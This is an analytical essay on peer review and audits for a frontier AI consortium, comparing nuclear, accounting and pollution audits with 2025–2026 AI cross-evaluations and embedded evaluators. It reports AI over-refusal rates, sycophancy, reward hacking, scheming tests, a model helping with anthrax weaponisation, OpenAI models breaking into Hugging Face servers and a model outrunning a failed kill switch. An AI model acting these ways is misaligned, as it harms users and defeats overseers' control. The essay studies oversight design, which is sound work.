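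The utilities also had little to lose by letting each other in. Most were regional monopolies, so a visiting engineer from another state could not use what he saw to take their customers. The chief executives were few enough to know each other, so a bad grade at the annual meeting was embarrassing.

Even so, embarrassment did not always work. Rees's best-known case is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that INPO had criticised for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered it to close after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. The board might have ignored the assessment if the NRC had not closed the plant.

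A regulator that backs up peer review may be tempted to rely on it too much. In 1991 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, responded to a request that raised this concern by examining whether the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own oversight. The two bodies remain close. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*, in Nuclear News, includes a photograph of the NRC's chair joining INPO's Jeff Place for a talk at the institute's conference of chief executives in November 2025. Such contact is probably necessary, but the threat of closure is only credible if the regulator keeps its own inspectors.

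### Whether oil companies could copy it

After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 workers, a presidential commission, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, looked to INPO as a model. *Safety is not proprietary*, a chapter of the commission's report, argued that the oil industry had to transform its safety culture to earn access to energy on federal property. The commission asked whether oil companies could do this with a self-policing body like INPO "as a supplement to government oversight" (quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*).

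The obstacles were considerable. Oil & Gas Journal noted that the oil industry has many more kinds of company than nuclear power, that its rigs move, and that there can be more than one right way to drill a well. Oil companies also compete, so they have to consider antitrust law and their trade secrets. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) found that the nuclear industry's experience resembled the challenge facing offshore drilling, despite significant differences.

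The commission wanted the new body to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute because the institute also lobbies for the industry, but in 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute. An AI consortium that lobbies for its members would face the same conflict if it also inspected them, because a bad report could give the politicians it lobbies arguments against its position.

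Like the nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few and would suffer from each other's accidents. But they compete as fiercely as oil companies, and their methods change faster than those of either industry.

### The same method in more than thirty countries

In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, the world's nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It covers nearly every commercial reactor, in more than 30 countries. Its original regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo send teams drawn from several operators to watch work at a plant, much as INPO's teams do.

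Before 2011, WANO aimed to review each plant at least once every six years, compared with every two years for INPO. The reviews mainly covered how staff ran and maintained a plant, and left its design largely to national regulators. This was a serious gap at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where a tsunami in March 2011 knocked out the cooling and three reactors melted down. A review team could have found the operators competent without checking whether the sea wall was high enough.

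That October, WANO's members agreed to shorten the interval between reviews to four years, with a follow-up in between, and to add emergency preparedness, severe accidents and aspects of plant design to the reviews. They also decided to review companies' head offices, and new reactors before they start up. The shorter interval alone meant 50% more reviews, so WANO needed more staff and more loans from its members.

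Like INPO, WANO keeps its reports confidential. Plant workers are more likely to admit mistakes to a visitor who won't publish them. But the public can't tell whether an operator acted on a bad review, so all the pressure to act has to come from people who have seen the report.

In a worldwide group, that pressure is weaker. No world regulator can close a plant whose owner ignores WANO, and operators don't all depend on one insurer. Chief executives have less reason to dread the opinion of someone from another continent whom they meet every two years. Reviewers work in different languages and through different regional centres, which makes it harder to apply one standard everywhere. INPO's reviews also concentrated on operations and might have missed the problem with Fukushima's sea wall too, so the accident there doesn't prove that this weakness causes accidents. But WANO's history suggests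 that a review method can spread around the world much more easily than the sanctions that back it.

### When accountants reviewed accountants

From 1977, US accounting firms ran a peer review programme for firms that audited listed companies. Every three years, another firm examined the reviewed firm's quality controls and a sample of its audits. The reviewer then gave a clean, modified or adverse opinion, which anyone could read. The reviewed firm usually chose and paid its reviewer.

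| | INPO | WANO | US accounting firms until 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the reviewers | The institute | The association | Usually the firm under review |
| Time between reviews | About 2 years | 6 years at most, later 4 | 3 years |
| Who learns the result | The company; other chief executives learn the grade | The operator | Anyone |
| Who can act if members don't | A regulator that can close a plant | Each country's regulator | The stock-market regulator |

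Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox found in *The credibility of self-regulation* (2005) that accounting firms gained clients after a clean review opinion and lost them after a modified or adverse one. Companies therefore seem to have believed that the opinions were informative about an auditor's quality, even though everyone knew how the reviewers were chosen.

Clients could only react to differences that reviewers reported, and critics of the programme complained that the largest firms never failed. If they were right, the result rests mostly on evidence from smaller firms. A small firm's reviewer could give it a bad opinion without worrying much about revenge, but the biggest firms had only a few peers who could review them and dealt with the same ones repeatedly.

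Arthur Andersen was one of those five big firms. Around the turn of 2002, Deloitte & Touche gave Andersen a clean opinion in a peer review. Andersen's client Enron had gone bankrupt weeks earlier after years of misleading accounts. In March 2002 prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies.

Leniency may explain Deloitte's opinion, but so may the review's limited scope. Reviewers looked at a firm's general system of quality control and some of its audits, while a separate committee handled allegations about particular failed audits. A firm with a decent system on paper can still give in to one very profitable client, much as a chemical company with a certified management system can keep polluting.

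Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which put a new public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, in charge of inspecting these auditors. Its inspectors do not work for competing firms. But Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in *Auditing the auditors* (2010) that clients didn't react to the board's inspection reports as they had to peer reviews. The reports gave no overall verdict, and the law keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Lennox and Pittman concluded that the public knew less about differences between auditors than before.

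Replacing peers with independent inspectors therefore won't automatically give outsiders better information, so a consortium has to decide separately who inspects and who sees the result. The new inspections may still have improved audits at least as well as peer review did, because inspectors can make a firm correct its faults without telling the firm's clients.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

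In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar to member review on a small scale. Each ran its in-house safety tests on the other's public models through the API, the ordinary connection programmers use to send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of the external filters that would otherwise have blocked the tests. Both companies published their results on 27 August.

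In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for Anthropic and compared them with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In their most labour-intensive test, a version of Claude played the user and invented awkward situations. A second copy of Claude marked the conversations, usually without being told which model it was marking. Each set of scores was an average over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

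Anthropic found no model egregiously misaligned. Overall, OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, including planning attacks and making drugs. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. But o3 refused reasonable requests most often, in about 4% of a set of extreme test cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

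OpenAI (2025) ran its own tests on the two Claude models. The models followed a developer's rules well when a user tried to override those rules, but they were somewhat easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, which avoided false statements but made them less useful. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the best results on scheming, where a model pursues hidden aims.

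Both companies warned against precise comparisons, with good reason. Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in the unfamiliar format in about 6% of all conversations. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, a more powerful model, because its tools could not handle it. One of OpenAI's tests was biased against its own models, because human testers had found the attacks by probing those models and OpenAI then replayed them on Claude. Claude may have done well partly because the testers had not looked for its particular weaknesses.

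The two reports show little sign of leniency or hostility. The company that tested o3 and GPT-4.1 reported that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models, and also that GPT-4.1 had explained how to turn anthrax into a weapon. A hostile or lenient reviewer would probably have left out one of these findings. The companies exchanged results before publishing to avoid misunderstandings. That was fair, but in a regular programme it would also let each side ask for gentler wording.

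The exercise came too late to influence any release, since all the models were already on sale. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5. OpenAI called the tests straightforward to run, but Bowman and colleagues wrote that such coordination requires "substantial logistical investment" and would remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing. They thought publishing test materials for everyone to use would scale better.

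### A second exchange, and Musk's proposal

OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed a more formal, legally binding agreement in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, a Taiwanese summary of reporting by The Information. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and would promise to keep none of the other's data.

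Accounts differ on what became of the deal. The Information's original headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, suggests that the companies came close, and the Taiwanese summary adds that it was unclear whether they had finished. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described ongoing negotiations, as did the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) in October. But Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relayed a claim that the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. This is weak evidence, because Ehsan was citing a podcast's summary of other reporting. None of these accounts mentions any completed tests.

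On 14 September 2026, Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company SpaceX, told a technology conference in Los Angeles that the main competitors should run their safety tests on all of each other's models, so that no company would be the only one checking its own. ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026) lists the companies he had in mind as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, his own company and "three or four" leading Chinese firms. According to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, he wanted the tests to take place before release. He admitted the system might not be perfect but thought it far more likely to find problems. He also said that his rivals had not agreed to it.

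Testing before release would correct the worst limitation of the 2025 exercise, and several sets of tests should catch more problems than one set would. But with eight or nine companies each testing all the others' models, every new round of models would need 56 or 72 pairings. American and Chinese companies would have to show each other unreleased models, with no regulator above them both. WANO faces the same difficulty, but AI companies are also racing each other.

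The plan also does not specify what happens after an alarm. Musk's answer was that a company would face legal risk if it released a model after a rival had warned it. Ehsan quotes him as saying that "the liability in that case would be enormous". A warning on file would help someone who later sued. But Ehsan points out that this record also gives companies a reason not to join, because a company that never lets its rivals test anything never receives a warning.

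### Testing a model and inspecting a company

The 2025 exercise and Musk's proposal both concern a rival's models, while INPO's reviewers examine how a company works. The difference matters because most commitments in an AI consortium cover the company's conduct, like the six items proposed earlier for the White House Accord.

| What the consortium wants to know | What a rival can learn through an API | What an inspector needs |
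|---|---|---|
| Does the model help with dangerous requests? | A good deal, for the requests tried | The same tests, plus versions without filters |
| Did the company finish its promised tests before release? | Nothing | Dated test records |
| Are the training environments closed to the internet? | Nothing | Network settings and approvals |
| Can staff stop a model that misbehaves? | Nothing | A drill |
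| Did the company report every incident? | Only whether a known victim's case is missing | The incident log |

The fourth row has a real example. According to Fladgate, an automated kill switch failed on 20 September 2026, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it manually. A competitor could have sent that model a million questions through an API without discovering the faulty switch.

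Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the specific settings of a test. Inspecting the company can also show whether its systems are guarded well enough to limit the damage when a model does something no test predicted.

A consortium also doesn't need rivals to test models that are already on sale. Gray Swan, a start-up, compares models from many companies. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports Gray Swan's results on reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Competitors' staff would be more useful on subjects where outsiders know too little to ask the right questions,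 such as how a training run is set up.

The outside assessors that OpenAI has hired can receive unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and time with its engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Few companies would give a competitor such intrusive access.

### Mutual leniency

Mutual leniency is an exchange of favours in which members go easy on each other's failings. It can arise without anyone proposing it if reviewers remember that the companies they review will soon be reviewing theirs.

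Suppose that a bad review costs a company $10 million in lost business, and that a company always takes revenge on a member that has given it one. Three members, drawn at random, review each company. In a group of six, the chance that the offended company will be among the critic's next reviewers is 3 in 5, so honesty has an expected cost of $6 million. In a group of 20 the chance is 3 in 19 and the cost is about $1.6 million. In a group of 120 it is 3 in 119, or about $250,000. (All these figures are invented.)

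One advantage of peer review in a large consortium is that the same members are less likely to keep reviewing each other. This advantage disappears if companies choose their own reviewers, as accounting firms did, because a company can always find a friendly one. It also disappears if only six of 120 members know enough to review a frontier developer, because those six will keep reviewing each other, as the biggest accounting firms did.

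The simplest remedy is for the consortium's own staff to pick the reviewers and never let two companies review each other. In a group of six, for example, each company could review the next one in a circle. No company could then retaliate directly against its reviewer, but all six could still be lenient and expect the same from everyone else. Someone outside the circle therefore needs to repeat a few reviews, just as with a central monitor. Permanent staff can also lead each team, as at INPO, so that no engineer on loan from a member signs the verdict alone.

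Reviewers should put every serious finding in writing. The liability concern Musk raised gives the reviewed company a strong reason to ask for a private conversation instead, and a reviewer who expects the same favour later may agree.

### Rivalry and trade secrets

Reviewers from competing companies can also be too harsh, because their employer may gain customers if a bad finding delays a rival's launch. The utilities had little reason to be harsh, because shutting one plant rarely brought a distant utility any business.

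A consortium can reduce a rival's temptation to raise false alarms by having someone else decide what to do about them. The rival reports what it did and what happened, the developer replies, and a neutral team tries to reproduce the result within a few days. Someone with no stake in either company then decides whether to recommend a delay. The consortium can also count how many of each reviewer's alarms fail to reproduce. One or two failures mean little, but the consortium should stop using a company as a reviewer if its alarms usually fail to reproduce and always concern its closest competitor.

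Protecting secrets is probably the harder problem. Ehsan notes that a tester could use its access for distillation, the kind of copying Meserole described to Congress, so even testing through an API carries a risk. A promise to delete the data, like the one OpenAI and Anthropic discussed, helps only if someone can check the deletion. An engineer who has spent two weeks inside a rival's laboratory will also remember what he saw there. Competition law further limits what rivals may tell each other.

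Companies worry about this even when the visitors are not competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* describes two precautions that AI companies and outside evaluators were discussing. A company's employees would watch the evaluators at work, and an evaluator placed inside one developer could not work at another at the same time. A peer reviewer cannot follow the second rule because he already works for another developer. A consortium could instead keep him off competing projects for some months after a visit, but his employer would then lose more than two weeks of his time.

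A better remedy is to limit what peers inspect. They can learn a lot about a company's care from its network approvals, incident logs and shutdown drills, but fairly little about how to train its models. Members' security staff could check these on the host company's computers and take away only a list of findings. The consortium could leave source code and training data to people who don't work for a member. Some material won't fit neatly into this division. A person with experience of such negotiations told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

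### Finding enough reviewers

A visit like the one to Nine Mile Point takes 40 person-weeks on site, five times the figure used for a whole review in the earlier examples. If six frontier developers each had such a visit every year, the visits would take 240 person-weeks in total. Each developer would lend the equivalent of nearly one full-time specialist, which companies of their size can spare.

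The burden grows quickly if the consortium adds members that can't supply qualified reviewers. If it gave 20 members the same review and all the reviewers still came from the original six, each of the six would have to provide 133 person-weeks a year, or about three full-time people. With 120 members, it would be 800 person-weeks, or about 17 people. The companies also need these people for their own safety testing, so the consortium could make its most important members less safe.

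Reserving the long visits for the top tier would avoid most of this. Shared tests would also help. OpenAI concluded from the 2025 exercise that common software and standards would make further rounds easier. A lower-tier member could run a standard test itself, and a reviewer could check a sample of the results.

Many of the remaining checks require no knowledge of frontier models. A bank's security engineer can compare a list of approved internet connections with the actual network settings, and may do it better than an AI researcher. If the bank is also a member, lending her for two weeks a year would be a fair contribution, and she would learn how another company keeps its test systems closed.

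## Outside audits and embedded evaluators

An outside assessor has no competing model to sell, so a developer can show it source code and training records that it would hide from a rival. But the developer usually chooses the assessor and decides how much it sees. At the end of 2025, most assessors still had only the access any customer has. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months, with access to internal systems. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let in embedded evaluators in autumn 2026, on quite different terms.

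Whoever commissions an assessment has six things to decide:

| Choice | An assessment that proves little | One that proves more |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One model that is already on sale | All important models, plus test environments and safety decisions |
| Access | An ordinary customer's connection | Unreleased models, internal records and private talks with staff |
| Length | A few days | Months, with a return after each major change |
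| Who picks the assessor | The developer | Someone with no stake in the result |
| Who pays | The developer, which may not renew the contract | A common fund |
| Who may publish | The developer has to approve the report | The assessor, apart from narrow redactions |

A good choice in one row doesn't make up for a bad one in another. For example, an assessor that sees everything but isn't allowed to publish can help the developer fix its problems, but the other consortium members learn nothing. The White House Accord requires signatories to hire an auditor by the end of December but leaves most of these choices to each company.

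The length of an audit matters partly because AI systems change often. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose examining a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, adding a review after a new release or a serious incident, and using automated monitoring for whatever changes daily. A finding would lapse once the conditions it depended on no longer held.

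### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. A high level doesn't mean the company did well, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time | Main evidence | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
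| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests on several versions of a model, with filters on and off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing use, incidents and decisions; interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
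| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; the right to examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; unannounced inspections; usually several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

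The main difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is that an AAL-2 auditor verifies the company's account of what it did instead of relying on it. After three weeks of testing, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could repeat a sample of the company's tests and confirm that staff had followed the release procedure.

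Most of the six items proposed earlier for the White House Accord need an AAL-2 audit, because the evidence is in network settings, incident logs and repair records. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it, so if a developer kept a second, secret incident log, only an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit would have a good chance of finding it.

An auditor can also draw the wrong conclusion about a company from a correct test result. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds. Suppose an auditor correctly finds that a public chatbot refuses to help with break-ins. The company's staff may be using a less restricted model internally, or the company may relax a filter the following week. The same model may behave differently once it controls software tools. Someone may also steal the model weights and run the model without its safeguards. OpenAI's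 models entered Hugging Face's servers during an internal test, so an audit of OpenAI's public products could easily have missed the danger.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 for every frontier developer and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced. In January 2026 its authors thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would gain work if developers followed the advice. The levels are no less useful for comparing assessments because of this.

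### Six days on site after the Hugging Face break-in

After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from another non-profit. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first had two days on site, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. That is at most 18 person-days, less than a tenth of the time the nuclear reviewers spent at Nine Mile Point.

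The researchers had far more material than three people could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results often left out key details, or were wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. He also said that there is a lack of good methods for overseeing many agents that work together, as agents did in the break-in.

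Extra days would have helped with the reading but not with the missing methods. Checking the agents' work by hand also has limits. If agents summarise 10,000 logs and researchers reread 100 of them at random without finding a serious mistake, the same arithmetic as for clean test runs shows that up to about 3% of the summaries, or 300, could still be seriously wrong, and one of those could be for a log that is crucial to investigating a break-in.

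A team that already worked inside OpenAI would at least have known where the logs were and which engineers to ask. It might also have looked at the test environment before the break-in.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

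Anthropic announced the first team a month later. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants outsiders to see the confidential material and publish their conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish. Independence includes owning no shares in the company and not depending on it for money or operations.

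There are three tiers of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

1. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on these terms.
2. In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluators can challenge these in public.
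3. In the top tier, evaluators have similar publication rights and roughly the access of an employee. METR is the only one so far.

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of the company's own risk teams. Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (their internal design). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share it when the question is important enough. The concern is reasonable, since METR signed an agreement with OpenAI a month later. METR also keeps the team separate, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other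 projects can't see the team's work.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories the two sides defined in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports.

### What redaction left of METR's evidence

Three weeks after that announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It opens with a statement about redactions. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which sounds much broader than a few narrow categories. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.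 The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much is missing, but they still can't follow the reasoning from evidence to conclusion. This is a particular problem here because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Honest experts might have disagreed about it, but outsiders have only METR's interpretation.

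Redactions aren't always so damaging. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from an earlier exercise with four developers, states that nothing METR redacted was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

In a consortium, the other members are the developers that Anthropic doesn't want to help. A member that wants to know whether Anthropic keeps its commitments would probably have to accept METR's verdict and the list of gaps. That should be enough for a commitment such as closing a test environment, because the verdict can be specific without revealing how the company trains its models. It works less well for a broad judgement about the risk from AI research.

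Gyges wrote before Anthropic published the terms, but his objections cover more than the terms. He argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. He thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to decline the job.

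METR's publications so far don't suggest that these ties have stopped it from criticizing Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with AI research and found that it did not adequately support its own conclusion. The report relied on a survey about how people use the models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and framing. Anthropic's ability to end the access is a harder objection to answer, since a large bank can't remove the examiners its regulators place inside it after a bad report. Anthropic compares its evaluators to these examiners but admits that the comparison is imperfect.

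### Four assessors at OpenAI

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release, according to its account of external testing. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors, each with its own task, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has published the most detailed terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs of subversion, in which a model works against its developers' control or against the alignment of its successors. They will ask whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether someone reading a model's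 reasoning would notice it.

Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will examine how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

METR will first examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model receives rewards for succeeding at tasks. METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitoring systems.

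Goodfire studies models' internal workings. It will help monitor and debug training runs and publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but other members of a consortium shouldn't count its work as an audit.

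| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Assessors | METR; SecureBio and Accenture's AI business Faculty on more limited terms | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Staff and time | METR: six people; Amodei's pledge was for ongoing access | Apollo: six people for four months. Transluce: six weeks |
| Subject | METR: risks, incidents and company practices | Alignment and safeguards in training and internal use, divided into separate tasks |
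| Access | METR: roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, code, data and records, depending on the task |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, architecture | Apollo: whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds |
| Talking to staff | METR: much as a colleague would | Apollo: pre-approved staff, and others on request |
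| Publishing | METR needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions; SecureBio needs approval | Apollo will publish two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement, quoted by Mowshowitz, bars Apollo from publishing information based on what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can report this if the logs show the gap. Otherwise it needs OpenAI's confirmation, and if OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and faulty memories, but it also gives the company control over evidence that exists only in its employees' memories, as evidence of a skipped test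 often would.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Altman pledged "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would probably make an employee with a serious complaint about OpenAI hesitate to contact Apollo.

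Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can approve the members of the research teams in many cases. It also cites a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists and thinks OpenAI chose good assessors, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

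OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and share what it learns. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and can obtain statements from the company about things they have learned informally.

OpenAI is right that there is no settled standard, but there was more guidance than OpenAI implied in its reply. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, had already published AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that Brundage and colleagues discuss. METR had also published proposals a month before OpenAI's announcement, including private interviews with staff. OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to know what its employees can see. If Altman meant his words in their ordinary sense, the November terms fall short of them.

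Outside evaluations with narrow tasks, such as Apollo's, may still satisfy the White House Accord, which OpenAI cites and which doesn't promise employee-level access. Narrow tasks also have the advantage of giving Apollo four definite questions to answer, whereas a small team with broad access to a company could spend months deciding what to look at. OpenAI's published protocols also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and any consortium would need rules on these.

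### The Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on 18 September, after the companies made their pledges but before their announcements. The letter has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce or SecureBio, so they have an interest in good terms for evaluators. The table compares the letter's five conditions with the two programmes.

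| Minimum condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control and no other significant business with the developer | Mostly met for METR; not met for SecureBio, which needs approval to publish | Partly met for Apollo, given the rule on conversations; doubtful for Goodfire |
| Several organisations with different expertise | Weak so far, since only METR has deep access | Met, with four |
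| Open methods, findings and terms; redactions only for a limited time and to protect critical interests | Partly met; METR describes the gaps, but Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence on AI research | Partly met; Apollo can explain its limits |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Uncertain, since the access is voluntary | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Close, except for the architecture | Not met |

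Anthropic's exception for architecture goes beyond the letter, which allows exceptions only to protect the data of customers and other third parties. The letter's rule is strict, given that evaluators may visit a competitor next. A consortium could perhaps let one or two people see the architecture and keep them from visiting other developers for a year.

OpenAI uses more organisations as assessors than Anthropic does, but its four assessors have separate tasks, so they will seldom check the same claim. If Apollo overlooks a sign of subversion, Transluce probably won't find it while reviewing a different set of tests.

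The letter's condition on retaliation is the hardest to judge from published terms. Neither company has to admit the same evaluator again, so even an evaluator with secure funding can lose the access that gives people a reason to listen to it.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether auditors tell the truth about the companies that hire them comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires many of its more polluting factories to commission a yearly audit and send the results to its pollution regulator. Factories traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, carried out with the regulator.

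They took 473 factories and randomly put 233 of them under new rules. The other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Under the new rules:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. A separate technical team revisited a random sample of the factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
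4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

The researchers also sent teams to measure pollution at factories audited under the old rules, to test the honesty of the usual audits. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories broke the limit for particulates, or fine dust, but the teams found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

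The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly at the factories with the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

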